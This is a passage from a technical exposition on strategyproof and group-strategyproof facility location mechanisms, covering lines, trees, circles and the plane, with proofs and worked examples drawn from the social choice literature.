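This rule's strategyproofness depends on the symmetry of distance. An agent whose peak is at 0 but who prefers 1 to −1 could gain by reporting a positive location. Such a preference is single-peaked, so the rule is not strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda describe every rule of this kind. We start with a min–max rule and remove some open intervals from the set of possible sites. No removed interval may contain a parameter p_S. If the min–max rule would place the facility inside a removed interval, the facility goes to the nearer end of that interval instead. The switch between ends must occur exactly at the midpoint, because agents on either side of the midpoint prefer different ends.

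Rules with gaps are useful when only some sites are available. Suppose a town can build only on plots at 0 and 10. Placing the facility on the plot nearer to the median report is SP if agents care only about distance and a median of exactly 5 always leads to the same plot. Rounding the median down to the nearest available plot isn't SP. With agents at 2, 9 and 12, that rule builds at 0, but the agent at 9 can report 10 and move the facility to 10.

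If agents may have other single-peaked preferences, the town can ask each agent directly which plot it prefers and take a majority vote. Massó and Moreno de Barreda use such a rule to show that an SP rule can depend on more than the peaks.

### Randomized mechanisms

A randomized mechanism is SP in every realization if it is a lottery over deterministic SP mechanisms, with probabilities that don't depend on the reports. We can then apply the menu test to each deterministic mechanism separately. For example, random dictator is a lottery over dictatorships. In each dictatorship, the dictator's menu is the whole space and the facility goes to the dictator's report, while every other agent's menu contains a single point.

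Such a lottery is also SP in expectation, and so is a mixture of randomized mechanisms f_k that are themselves SP only in expectation. If the mixture uses f_k with probability q_k, agent i's expected cost is, because expectation is linear,

q_1·cost(f_1(x), x_i) + q_2·cost(f_2(x), x_i) + ...

Suppose a mechanism chooses at random among several strategyproof mechanisms, with fixed probabilities. Agent i's expected cost is then a weighted sum of its costs under each one. A lie by agent i can't lower any term, so it can't lower the sum. Chan and colleagues use such a mixture to combine MinMaxP, which uses a prediction, with a mechanism that ignores it.

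The argument fails if agents can influence the probabilities. Suppose a mechanism picks one of the reports, with probabilities proportional to their distances from 0. With agents at 1 and 4, it picks 4 with probability 4/5, so the agent at 1 has an expected cost of 4/5 × 3 = 2.4. If this agent reports 2 instead, the probability of picking 4 falls to 2/3, and the agent's expected cost falls to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3, or about 2.33.

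LRM is SP in expectation even though its midpoint component is manipulable. The argument for a single agent is part of Procaccia and Tennenholtz's proof. Suppose an agent reports a location beyond the rightmost report and moves the right end a distance d farther away. LRM picks the right end with probability 1/4, so this adds d/4 to the agent's expected cost. The midpoint moves by d/2 and is picked with probability 1/2, which lowers the expected cost by at most d/4. The lie therefore cannot reduce the agent's total expected cost. The same argument applies to the left end.

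An agent alone at one end can also move that end inwards by lying, but this moves both the end and the midpoint away from the agent, and the opposite end either stays put or moves away too. All other lies leave both ends in place, so they change nothing.

For example, if the agents are at 0, 1 and 5, the agent at 1 has an expected cost of 2 under LRM. If it reports −1, the left end moves from 0 to −1 and the midpoint moves from 2.5 to 2, but the agent's expected cost is still 2. If it reports −5, the midpoint moves past the agent's true location to 0, and its expected cost rises to 3.

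A mechanism that gives the midpoint a higher probability than LRM does is not SP. If the midpoint has probability q and each end has probability (1 − q)/2, an agent at one end can report a location d farther out, which moves that end by d and the midpoint by d/2. Moving the end raises the agent's expected cost by (1 − q)d/2, and moving the midpoint can lower it by qd/2, so the mechanism is SP only if q is at most 1/2. With q = 0.6 and two agents at 0 and 1, the agent at 1 could lower its expected cost from 0.5 to 0.4 by reporting 2.

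No other way of drawing the outcome would make LRM SP in every realization. Suppose LRM were a lottery over finitely many deterministic SP mechanisms. Each would have to be unanimous, because LRM always places the facility at a location that everyone reports. When the reports are 0 and 1, at least one of these mechanisms would place the facility at 1/2. Because that mechanism is SP and unanimous, it is uncompromising, so it would still choose 1/2 if the second agent reported 2. But for reports of 0 and 2, LRM places the facility only at 0, 1 or 2, so it cannot be such a lottery.

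### Common errors

A proof of strategyproofness must cover every set of reports by the other agents, because a mechanism may leave no room to gain by lying at one profile but allow it at another. For example, a trimmed mean for five agents discards the lowest and highest reports and averages the other three. With two agents at 0 and three at 3, the facility goes to 2 and nobody can gain by lying. With agents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, however, the agent at 3 can gain by reporting 10. The mechanism then averages 1, 2 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, so the facility moves from 2 to 7/3, closer to that agent.

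Ties can also make an otherwise sound rule manipulable. With an even number of reports, statisticians usually define the median as the average of the two middle ones, but this version isn't SP. With agents at 0, 2, 4 and 10, it places the facility at 3, but the agent at 4 can move the facility to 4 by reporting 6. Always choosing the left middle report, or always the right one, avoids the problem.

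A tie-breaking rule must also be consistent across profiles. Suppose a mechanism takes reports from two agents and places the facility at 0 or 10, whichever is nearer to the rightmost report. If that report is exactly 5, the facility goes to 0 when both agents report 5 and to 10 when only one does. With agents at 2 and 5, truthful reports place the facility at 10. The agent at 2 can move it to 0 by reporting 5, since both reports are then 5. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that tie-breaking preserves strategyproofness only if moving a report to the right never moves the facility to the left.

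Checking only lies close to the truth can miss lies that help an agent. Suppose the facility goes to 10 if the median report is at least 8 and to 0 otherwise. With agents at 1, 6 and 9, truthful reports place it at 0. The agent at 6 gains nothing by reporting 5 or 7, but reporting 8 moves the facility to 10 and reduces the agent's distance to it from 6 to 4. A computer search should therefore try reports across the whole range, record the resulting menu, and compare the truthful outcome with every point on it. Such a search can find a counterexample, but checking a finite grid of locations can't prove that a mechanism on a continuous line is SP.

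## When the single-agent check also rules out coalitions

An agent's menu contains only the outcomes that agent can bring about alone. A coalition can often reach outcomes that are on none of its members' menus, so an SP mechanism may still be open to joint lies. But for deterministic mechanisms that place one facility on a line, SP implies weak GSP, and it implies strong GSP if the mechanism is also onto.

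### Generalized medians are strongly GSP

A generalized median places the facility at the n-th smallest of 2n − 1 points, which are the n agents' reports and n − 1 phantoms. Suppose a coalition's joint lie moves the facility right, from y to y'. At least n points are at or to the left of y before the lie, but fewer than n are afterward, since otherwise the facility would still be at or to the left of y. The phantoms and the other agents' reports haven't moved, so some member j whose true location x_j is at or to the left of y must have reported a point to the right of y. That member's cost rises from y − x_j to y' − x_j.

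If the facility moves left, the same argument applies with the directions swapped. A joint lie that changes the outcome therefore hurts at least one member, and a lie that leaves the outcome unchanged affects nobody's cost. This is more than strong GSP requires, because strong GSP rules out a harmless change only if some member gains from it.

In the earlier example with agents at 2, 7 and 9 and phantoms at 4 and 5, the facility is at 5. The agents at 7 and 9 would both like it farther right, but exaggerating doesn't help them, because the report at 2 and the two phantoms stay at or below 5. Only the agent at 2 can move the facility to the right. If that agent reports 6, the facility moves to 6, and the agent's cost rises from 3 to 4.

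The proof also works for the min–max rules, which give each set T of agents a parameter p_T. The facility is at or to the left of y exactly when some set T has its parameter and all its members' reports at or to the left of y. If a joint lie moves the facility from y to a point on its right, at least one agent in that set must now report a point to the right of y. As before, this agent belongs to the coalition, is truly at or to the left of y, and loses. Medians with unequal weights, rules that pick the k-th smallest report, and dictatorships are min–max rules, so they are all strongly GSP.

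Border and Jordan proved that every deterministic, onto, SP mechanism on a line with distance costs is a min–max rule, so the three requirements coincide for such mechanisms. If a deterministic mechanism in this setting is SP and puts the facility at any location that all agents report, there is no need to check coalitions.

Alon and colleagues prove only weak GSP for the median. They warn that their group results fail under the stronger notion, but this is not true of the median. It is true of random dictator, which is weakly but not strongly GSP on a line.

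### Mechanisms that are not onto

Some SP mechanisms on a line have gaps in their menus and are not min–max rules. One example is the rule that builds on whichever of two plots is nearer to the median report. The counting argument doesn't cover such mechanisms, but a different proof shows that they are still weakly GSP. That proof assumes only that the mechanism is deterministic and SP.

Suppose a joint lie moves the facility right, from y to y', and every member of the coalition gains. A member whose true location is x_i gains only if y' is strictly between y and 2x_i − y, the point as far to the right of x_i as y is to the left. We now let the members switch from the truth to their lies one at a time, in order of true location from right to left.

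1. Before anyone switches, the facility is at y. By SP, the first member can't bring it closer, so after the first switch it is not strictly between y and 2x_1 − y.
2. The second member is at x_2 ≤ x_1, so the interval from y to 2x_2 − y lies inside the first member's interval. The facility is therefore outside the second interval too, and is at least as far from x_2 as y is.
3. By SP, the second member's switch can't reduce that distance. The facility is still not strictly between y and 2x_2 − y.
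4. The same reasoning applies to each later member. After the last switch, the facility is at y' and is not strictly between y and 2x_k − y, where x_k is the leftmost member's location.

The leftmost member therefore doesn't gain, which contradicts the assumption. If the facility moves left, we start with the leftmost member instead.

For example, let the facility be at 0 and the members at 3, 4 and 6. After the agent at 6 switches, the facility can't be strictly between 0 and 12. After the agent at 4 switches, it can't be strictly between 0 and 8. After the agent at 3 switches, it can't be strictly between 0 and 6, which is where it would have to be for that agent to gain.

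The order of the switches matters. If the agent at 3 switched first, SP would allow the facility to jump to 7, which does not help that agent but is much better than 0 for the agent at 6. The next step would then start with the facility inside the next agent's interval, and the argument would fail. The proof also relies on SP holding whatever the others report, because most members switch after others have already lied.

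The proof doesn't give strong GSP, because it rules out only the interior of each interval. The facility may still land on 2x_i − y, where member i's cost is the same as before. In the example, the agent at 3 might be able to move the facility from 0 to 6 without changing its own cost, which would put the facility at the other agent's location. This requires a gap in the menu of the agent at 3, since that menu can't contain any point strictly between 0 and 6. Onto SP mechanisms have no such gaps, but the two-plot rule does, and it fails strong GSP in this way.

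### The general condition behind the proof

The switching argument works because the members can be put in a suitable order. In *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) turned this into a condition on preferences, sequential inclusion, that makes SP and group strategyproofness equivalent. They restated the condition for any set of alternatives, not only locations, in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (2017).

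Fix a profile and two outcomes, an old one y and a new one y', and consider the agents who strictly prefer y' to y. Say that agent i precedes agent j if every outcome that i finds no better than y is strictly worse than y' for j. The profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every choice of y and y':

- of any two of these agents, at least one precedes the other;
- there is no cycle of agents in which each precedes the next but the next does not precede it.

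If every possible profile satisfies the condition, every deterministic SP rule is also group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition could move the outcome from y to y' and all its members would gain. The two requirements guarantee that some member precedes all the others. Let that member lie first. By SP, the result is no better than y for this member, so it is strictly worse than y' for every other member. We then treat this result as the old outcome, pick a member who precedes all the remaining ones, and repeat. When only one member is left, the current outcome is still strictly worse than y' for that member, whose lie would bring about y' and so be profitable, which contradicts SP.

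Single-peaked preferences on a line satisfy the condition. Suppose y' is to the right of y. Any agent who prefers y' to y has its peak to the right of y, so the locations it prefers to y form an interval that extends to the right from y. These intervals all start at y, so of any two, one contains the other. The agent with the larger interval precedes the agent with the smaller one, because a location outside the larger interval is also outside the smaller. With distance costs, the interval ends at 2x_i − y, which gives the right-to-left order used above.

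*Group strategy-proof social choice functions* (Barberà, 2008) gives an example in which the condition fails. Two voters choose which of two candidates, a and b, to admit to a club, and a single vote is enough to admit a candidate. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the outcomes as a alone, nobody, both, b alone. The second ranks them as b alone, nobody, both, a alone. If each votes for the candidate they like, the club admits both, although both voters would prefer to admit nobody. Neither can achieve this alone, because a voter who abstains while the other votes gets their worst outcome. For the first voter, admitting b alone is no better than admitting both, but it is the second voter's favourite outcome, so the first voter does not precede the second. By symmetry, the second does not precede the first either.

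In both the 2010 and 2017 papers, "group strategy-proof" means weak GSP, not the intermediate notion from the same economists' work on rules with two possible outcomes.

Sequential inclusion is sufficient for an SP rule to be weakly GSP, but a particular SP rule may be weakly GSP without it. Barberà states a converse that covers all SP rules together. If every SP rule on a given set of preferences, and on each of its subsets, is also group strategyproof, then the given set must satisfy sequential inclusion.

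### Why a theorem on single-peaked preferences may not cover distances

Le Breton and Zaporozhets also prove that SP and weak GSP coincide, but under a different condition, called richness. A set of admissible preferences is rich if, whenever an agent prefers y' to y and y' is the favourite under some admissible preference, the set contains a preference that meets two requirements. It has y' as its unique favourite, and it ranks y strictly above every other outcome that the agent originally found no better than y.

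Their proof starts with a coalition that can move the outcome from y to y', to the benefit of all its members, and changes the members' preferences in this way one at a time. Each change leaves the outcome at y. If a change led to some other outcome w, SP would imply that w was no better than y under the agent's old preference. Then w would be strictly worse than y under the new preference, and the agent would gain by reporting the old one. So the outcome is still y after all the changes, although y' is now every member's favourite. But the members could also start from the reports that produce y' and switch to their new preferences one at a time. Each switch must leave the outcome at y', because otherwise the member switching would gain by keeping its earlier report. An SP rule must therefore choose y' at the new preferences, which contradicts the outcome being y.

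The set of all single-peaked preferences on a line is rich, but the set of distance preferences isn't. For example, an agent at 1 might compare an old site at 0 with a new site at 1.5. The agent finds 2 no better than 0, because both are one unit away. Richness then requires a preference with its peak at 1.5 that ranks 0 above 2. A single-peaked preference can do this if it falls steeply to the right of its peak, but the only distance preference with that peak ranks 2 above 0.

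This gap remains even though distance preferences are a special case of single-peaked ones. Allowing fewer preferences leaves fewer true preferences and lies to check, so more mechanisms are SP. Le Breton and Zaporozhets's theorem covers mechanisms that are SP for all single-peaked preferences, but the two-plot rule is SP only for distances. Sequential inclusion avoids this problem because, as Barberà points out, it is a condition on each profile separately. If it holds for all single-peaked profiles, it also holds for those in which agents rank sites by distance.

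The equivalence extends beyond facilities that everybody wants nearby. According to Barberà, sequential inclusion also holds for single-dipped preferences, in which an agent has one worst location and, on either side of it, prefers sites that are farther away. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) considers facilities such as dog parks, which dog owners want close to home and some of their neighbours want far away. Sequential inclusion can fail for such mixed groups, but Barberà gives a weaker condition that still makes every SP rule weakly GSP, provided that agents can have enough different preferences.

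### Trees

The median of a tree is strongly GSP for the same reason as the median on a line. Let n be odd, and let m be the median, so that each branch leading away from m contains fewer than half of the agents. Suppose a joint lie moves the facility to another point m', and let B be the branch at m that contains m'. Since m' is the median of the reports, fewer than half of the reports are on the side of m' that contains m. This side includes m and everything outside B, so more than half of the reports are in B, although fewer than half of the agents are truly there.

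At least one coalition member must therefore have reported a location in the new branch while truly being outside it. A tree has only one path between two points, and this member's path to m' passes through m, so the member's cost rises by the distance from m to m'.

When n is even, there may be a stretch of medians, and the tree procedure of Alon and colleagues picks the one closest to its starting point. This gives the same result as adding one phantom at the starting point and taking the median of the resulting odd number of points. The proof still applies as long as the starting point does not depend on the reports, because the phantom then never moves.

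Other SP mechanisms on trees have the same property if they are onto. When one agent changes its report under any deterministic, onto, SP mechanism on a continuous tree, the facility either stays where it is or moves along part of the path between the agent's old and new reports. Filimonov and Meir (2021) show this in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees*, using a characterization by James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra.

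Strong GSP follows from this. Suppose a joint lie moves the facility from y to y', and the members switch to their lies one at a time, in any order. At some step the facility must enter the branch at y that contains y'. The path from the switching member's true location to its lie runs through y, and by SP the facility can't have moved towards the true location. So the member's true location is y or another point outside the branch, and its lie is inside. Its path to y' therefore passes through y, so it loses because y' is farther away than y.

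For mechanisms on a tree that are not onto, this argument isn't available, and sequential inclusion can fail. For example, on a star with three arms of length 1, a lie might move the facility from the end of the third arm to the centre. Agents at the ends of the first two arms would both gain. For the agent on the first arm, the end of the second arm is no better than the old site, since both are 2 away, but it is the other agent's own location. By symmetry, neither agent precedes the other. Vannucci (2019), in *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*, proves the equivalence for trees and many other networks, but like Le Breton and Zaporozhets assumes that agents may have any preference from a large set, and distance preferences are only part of that set. A mechanism on a tree that is not onto therefore needs a separate check for coalitions.

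### Medians that use a prediction

The results on medians also apply to MinMaxP, which moves a prediction π of the best location to the nearest point between the outermost reports. As a formula, the facility goes to

max{ smallest report, min{ largest report, π } }.

With agents at 0, 1 and 5, a prediction of 2 puts the facility at 2, a prediction of 7 puts it at 5, and a prediction of −3 puts it at 0.

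The formula gives the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms at π, which is the n-th smallest of these 2n − 1 points. If all reports are to the right of π, the phantoms take the first n − 1 places and the smallest report comes n-th. If all reports are to the left, the largest report comes n-th. If there are reports on both sides, or one exactly at π, the n-th point is at π. MinMaxP is therefore strongly GSP as well as SP, again provided that the reports don't influence the prediction.

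Chan and colleagues prove this directly. If the prediction π is between the outermost agents, a coalition can move the facility right only if every report is to the right of π. The leftmost agent must then join the lie, and it ends up farther from the facility. If π is to the left of all the agents, the facility is at the leftmost agent's location. Moving the facility right requires that agent to lie and end up farther away, and moving it left takes it farther from everyone. In the example with a prediction of 2, if the agents at 0 and 1 both report −10, the facility stays at 2 because 2 is still between the outermost reports, −10 and 5.

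Their version for trees starts at the prediction. If all agents are in one direction from it, the mechanism moves that way until it reaches an agent or a point with agents on at least two sides. This is the tree median of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms at the prediction, because a branch that leads away from the phantoms contains more than half of the 2n − 1 points only if it contains all n reports. The proof for tree medians therefore shows that this mechanism is strongly GSP, as Chan and colleagues also find.

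### Circles

On a circle, even a single agent can gain by misreporting when the rule minimizes the social cost. Suppose three people choose the time of a daily meeting on a 24-hour clock, and their ideal times are 0:00, 3:00 and 14:00. The total distance is 13 hours for a meeting at 0:00, 14 for 3:00 and 21 for 14:00, so the rule chooses 0:00. If the second person reports 5:00, the totals for 0:00, 5:00 and 14:00 become 15, 14 and 19, and the rule chooses 5:00. The second person is now two hours from the meeting instead of three. Exaggerating can't bring the facility closer on a line, but on a circle a report farther from 0:00 may also be closer to 14:00.

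Schummer and Vohra proved in 2002 that every deterministic, onto, SP mechanism on a circle is a dictatorship. Dictatorships are strongly GSP, so SP again implies strong GSP for deterministic, onto mechanisms, but only because dictatorships are the only ones that are SP.

The result is weaker for networks that contain a cycle along with other roads. Alon and colleagues report that some agent must dictate the outcome whenever all agents are on the cycle. This doesn't settle whether coalitions can gain when some agents are elsewhere. The result also depends on the circle being continuous. If the meeting can start only on the hour, the clock is a ring of 24 separate points, and Filimonov and Meir note that onto SP mechanisms on such rings are only "almost dictatorial".

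### When there are only a few possible sites

In the plane, SP doesn't generally imply even weak GSP, but it does if a deterministic mechanism has at most three possible outcomes. Barberà states this for any preferences, and it follows from the switching argument. Suppose every member of a coalition prefers the new site to the old one. Let the members switch to their lies one at a time, starting with those who strictly prefer the third site to the old one. These first members prefer both other sites to the old one, so by SP the facility stays where it is. The remaining members like the third site no better than the old one. They may be able to move the facility between the old and third sites, but none of them can move it to the new site, because that member would then gain from lying alone.

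If weak GSP is enough, a town that has shortlisted three plots therefore needs to check only single agents, wherever the plots and residents are. For longer shortlists, Barberà shows that if a rule has k possible outcomes and uses only the agents' rankings of them, it is weakly GSP as long as no coalition of k − 2 or fewer agents can make all its members better off. With four plots, it is enough to check single agents and pairs.

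## Coalitions in which every member gains

A deterministic SP mechanism that places one facility on a line is also weakly GSP. This can fail when the mechanism uses a lottery, when the facility can go anywhere in a plane, or when each agent cares about several locations, so weak GSP needs a separate check in these settings.

### Reporting a compromise

In the simplest joint lie, all members report the same point c, which each of them prefers to the truthful outcome. If the coalition contains all agents and the mechanism is unanimous, the facility goes to c. Smaller coalitions can sometimes achieve this too. For example, under the median of an odd number of reports, any coalition with more than half of the agents can place the facility at any point c by all reporting c, because the middle report is then c.

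If a deterministic mechanism is SP, then to check whether a coalition can lie so that every member gains, it is enough to consider lies in which all members report the same location. Suppose some joint lie moves the facility to y' and every member gains. The members can then change their reports to y' one at a time without moving the facility, as in the proof that onto SP mechanisms are unanimous, so every member still gains when they all report y'. Tang and colleagues use this step repeatedly in their proofs.

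To find the points in the plane that every coalition member prefers to the truthful facility, draw a circle around each member's true location that passes through that facility. Points inside all the circles are closer to every member, and moving the facility outside any circle hurts someone. Sui and Boutilier (2015) use these circles in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location* to bound how much a coalition can gain. Two members' circles overlap unless the facility is on the straight segment between their true locations. For both to gain, they must also be able to move the facility into the overlap by misreporting.

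As on a line, no agent is worse off at a lottery's average location than under the lottery itself, so that location is a good first candidate for a joint misreport. With straight-line distance, an agent is indifferent between the average and the lottery only if all possible sites lie in the same direction from the agent. Tang and colleagues use this to show that a unanimous, weakly GSP mechanism in the plane either picks one site for certain or randomizes only along the segment between two agents. Otherwise, all agents could gain by reporting the average location or a point very close to it.

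Random dictator therefore fails weak GSP in the plane whenever three agents are not on one line. If they are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 and report truthfully, each has an expected cost of 2/3. If all three report the centre, each has a cost of about 0.58. The same lie helps all three under a mechanism that Tang and colleagues propose, which chooses the average of all reports with probability 1/2 and a random agent's report otherwise. That mechanism is SP, but truthful reports give each agent an expected cost of about 0.62, which the lie again lowers to 0.58.

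A randomized mechanism may fail weak GSP even if no coalition can make every member gain by having them all report the same point, because members who report different points may produce a lottery that no common report can produce.

### Random dictator at a junction

On a network, the members of a coalition may all gain by reporting a junction. Alon and colleagues consider a star with three arms of length 1 and an agent at the end of each arm. Any two agents are 2 apart. Under random dictator, each agent's cost is 0 if the mechanism picks its own report and 2 if it picks either of the others, so its expected cost is 4/3. If all three report the centre, the facility is certain to go there and each agent's cost is 1.

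The table compares the agents' distances under truthful reports with their distances when all three report the centre.

| Agent picked | Agent 1's distance | Agent 2's distance | Agent 3's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Agent 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Expected distance | 4/3 → 1 | 4/3 → 1 | 4/3 → 1 |

Each of the first three rows is a dictatorship, which is strongly GSP. When the agents lie, each one loses 1 in the row where it is the dictator and gains 1 in each of the other two, so all three gain on average.

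Mixing mechanisms with fixed probabilities therefore preserves SP but can remove protection against coalitions. An agent who lies alone changes only the row in which it is the dictator, and it can only lose there. When several agents lie together, each may lose in its own row but gain more from the changes in the other members' rows.

Two agents can't make such a trade on any network, or in any other metric space. If both are truthful and the mechanism picks one of them, that agent is at the facility and the other is d(x_i, x_j) away, where d is distance. By the triangle inequality, no site gives the two agents a smaller combined distance. A joint lie therefore can't lower the sum of their expected costs, so at least one of them doesn't gain. A search that tested only single agents and pairs would find no lie that benefits everyone telling it under random dictator.

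Other mixtures fail on the same star. Alon and colleagues propose an SP mechanism for trees that picks each agent's report with probability 1/(n + 2) and the point with the lowest maximum cost with probability 2/(n + 2). With three agents at the ends of the star, it picks each report with probability 1/5 and the centre with probability 2/5, so each agent's expected cost is 2/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 6/5. Chan and colleagues point out that each agent's expected cost falls to 1 if all three report the centre.

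Chan and colleagues also mix this mechanism with the tree version of MinMaxP, which is strongly GSP, and find that the mixture is not even weakly GSP. For example, suppose the prediction is the centre of the star and the mixture uses the manipulable component with probability q. Truthful reports then give each agent an expected cost of 1 + q/5. Reporting the centre reduces this to 1, so the coalition gains whenever q is above 0.

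### Random dictator on a line and on a circle

On a line, random dictator is weakly GSP, meaning that no coalition of any size can lie in a way that benefits every member. The combined distance from a coalition's leftmost and rightmost members to the facility equals the distance between those two agents if the facility is between them, and is larger otherwise. If everyone is truthful and the mechanism picks a member of the coalition, the facility is between the two agents, so their combined distance is already as small as possible. If the mechanism picks an agent outside the coalition, the joint lie doesn't change the facility's location. The lie therefore can't lower the sum of the two agents' expected costs, so at least one of them doesn't gain.

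This proof requires costs to be proportional to distance. Suppose two agents are at 0 and 2, and each agent's cost is its squared distance from the facility. Random dictator gives each an expected cost of 2, but if both report 1, each has a cost of 1. Random dictator is still SP with these costs, because an agent who lies alone can only move the facility away from its own location. But even on a line, agents whose costs rise more than proportionally with distance can gain by all reporting a compromise location.

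The proof also works if all members of the coalition are on one half of a circle, since the two outermost members are then easy to identify. If the members are spread around the circle, nobody is outermost. Suppose three people choose the time of a daily meeting by random dictator, and their ideal times are 0:00, 8:00 and 16:00. We can look at them in pairs to show that they can't all gain.

The people at 0:00 and 8:00 have a combined distance of 8 hours to any meeting between those times, 16 hours to any meeting from 12:00 to 20:00, and between 8 and 16 hours to a meeting at any other time. With truthful reports, their combined distances in the three draws are 8, 8 and 16, a total of 32. If at least one of the three reports is a time from 12:00 to 20:00, the total is at least 16 + 8 + 8 = 32. The two can therefore both gain only if nobody reports a time from 12:00 to 20:00.

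Similarly, the people at 8:00 and 16:00 can both gain only if nobody reports a time from 20:00 to 4:00, and the people at 16:00 and 0:00 can both gain only if nobody reports a time from 4:00 to 12:00. These three ranges cover the whole clock, so every report rules out a gain for at least one pair.

Alon and colleagues prove the general result with a similar count. Agents outside the coalition don't affect the comparison, so we can ignore them. If two members are exactly opposite each other, their combined distance to any point is half the length of the circle, and they can't both gain. Otherwise, the proof goes as follows:

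1. For two members i and j, find the point opposite each of them. Call the pair nearly antipodal if no member is strictly between i and the point opposite j, or strictly between j and the point opposite i.
2. For such a pair, every member's true location is either on the shorter arc between i and j, where their combined distance is smallest, or on the arc between the two opposite points, where it is largest. Call the second arc the far arc. Both i and j can gain only if the lies put fewer reports on the far arc than the truth does.
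3. The number of nearly antipodal pairs is odd, say 2s + 1. Each member's true location is on the far arc of exactly s of these pairs, and every point on the circle is on the far arc of at least s of them.
4. Moving the reports therefore can't reduce the total number of reports on far arcs, so it can't reduce the number for every pair. At least one nearly antipodal pair contains a member who doesn't gain.

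In the meeting example, all three pairs are nearly antipodal, s is 1, and the far arcs are the three ranges that cover the clock. *Walking in circles* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) presents the result as a theorem of geometry. For any n old points and n new points on a circle, at least one old point is at least as far in total from the new points as from the old ones.

An SP lottery on a circle isn't always weakly GSP. Alon and colleagues also design a mechanism for circles that uses LRM when the agents fit on a semicircle and a different lottery when they don't. They prove that it is SP but report that it isn't weakly GSP.

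They conclude that random dictator is weakly GSP on a connected network if and only if the network's maximum degree is two. The degree of a point is the number of roads that meet there, so a network with maximum degree two is either a single chain of roads, which works like a line, or a circle.

At any junction of three or more roads, three agents can repeat the lie from the star. They are on different roads, each a short distance ε from the junction, and all report the junction instead of their true locations. Compared with truthful reporting, each agent is ε farther from the facility when the mechanism picks that agent's report and ε closer when it picks either of the other two. With n agents, each member's expected cost falls by ε/n. Groups cannot manipulate random dictator on a ring road, but adding one side street allows groups of three to do so.

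### The coordinate-wise median with straight-line distance

The coordinate-wise median extends the median to the plane by taking the median of each coordinate separately. When the number of agents is even, *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) uses the lower of the two middle values in every coordinate.

The menu test shows that this rule is SP. On a line, an agent's menu under the median is an interval. In the plane, an agent can choose its two reported coordinates independently, so its menu is a rectangle. A truthful report brings each coordinate of the facility as close to the agent's own as the rectangle allows, so the facility is at the point in the rectangle closest to the agent. The argument works for any distance that never falls when one coordinate difference grows and the other stays the same.

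With straight-line distance, however, two agents can both gain by misreporting together. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (10, 10). The median of each coordinate is 1, so the facility goes to (1, 1), and agents 1 and 2 each have a cost of 1. If both report (0.5, 0.5), the facility goes there, and each has a cost of √0.5, or about 0.71.

Before the joint lie, the facility matches agent 1's preferred location in the second coordinate but is 1 away in the first. After the lie, it is 0.5 away in each coordinate. Agent 1 gains because the straight-line distance is shorter when the same total difference is spread over two coordinates.

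Neither agent would choose this lie alone.

| Who reports (0.5, 0.5) | Facility | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 only | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 only | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Both | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each agent's lie helps the other but hurts the agent who tells it, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma, which can make a coalition's plan hard to carry out.

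Profiles like this one are not rare. With three agents who are not on one line, at least one pair can always gain. Any two agents can put the facility wherever they like by reporting the same point, and there is a point they both prefer unless the facility is on the segment between them. The facility cannot be on all three sides of the agents' triangle, so for at least one pair it is off the segment.

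With more agents, a result by Sui and Boutilier narrows the search for useful joint lies. If the facility's coordinate in some dimension is outside the range of the members' coordinates, the coalition gains nothing by misreporting in that dimension. For example, if every member is west of the facility, no joint lie can usefully move it west, so the members can gain only by moving it north or south.

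A coalition's possible gain grows with the distances involved. Sui and Boutilier show that no fixed number bounds it, using a similar lie in which agents at (a, 0) and (0, a) each save about 0.29a. The relative saving in their example is always 29%. They also tested median-like rules on electoral and geographic data and found that the odds of successful manipulation, the gains and the effect on social welfare were small. These results offer some reassurance to a town that wants to use the coordinate-wise median, but they can't replace a proof. A different deterministic rule wouldn't help either, since in the plane only dictatorships are both unanimous and weakly GSP.

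### The coordinate-wise median with city-block distance

City-block distance is the sum of the coordinate differences, which is how far someone walks on a rectangular grid of streets. With this distance, agents 1 and 2 gain nothing from the lie in the last example, because each is 1 away from (1, 1) and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 away from (0.5, 0.5).

City-block distance (p = 1) and straight-line distance (p = 2) both belong to the family of distances (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p), where a and b are the differences between two points in each coordinate. The joint lie changes each member's cost from 1 to 2^(1/p)/2. This is less than 1 for every p above 1, so the coordinate-wise median fails weak GSP for all such p.

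With city-block distance in two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median is weakly group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition's joint lie moves the facility by s in the first coordinate and t in the second.

1. If s is positive, the median of the first coordinates has moved. As on a line, at least one member i was on the side that the median moved away from, or exactly at the median, so its first coordinate difference rises by the full s. Its second coordinate difference can fall by at most t. Member i's cost therefore changes by at least s − t.
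2. If t is positive, the same reasoning gives a member j whose second coordinate difference rises by t. Its first can fall by at most s, so its cost changes by at least t − s.
3. If both are positive, the two changes add up to at least zero, so i and j can't both gain. If i and j are the same agent, its cost rises by s + t. If only one coordinate moves, the member who loses in that coordinate has no gain in the other to make up for it.

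The proof also covers rules that apply a different generalized median to each coordinate. Tang and colleagues suggest that such rules are weakly GSP here. They add that the same holds when distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, provided that we first rotate the axes so that the rule takes medians along the two diagonals. With medians along the original axes, the rule would not be weakly GSP, because the lie to (0.5, 0.5) would halve both members' costs.

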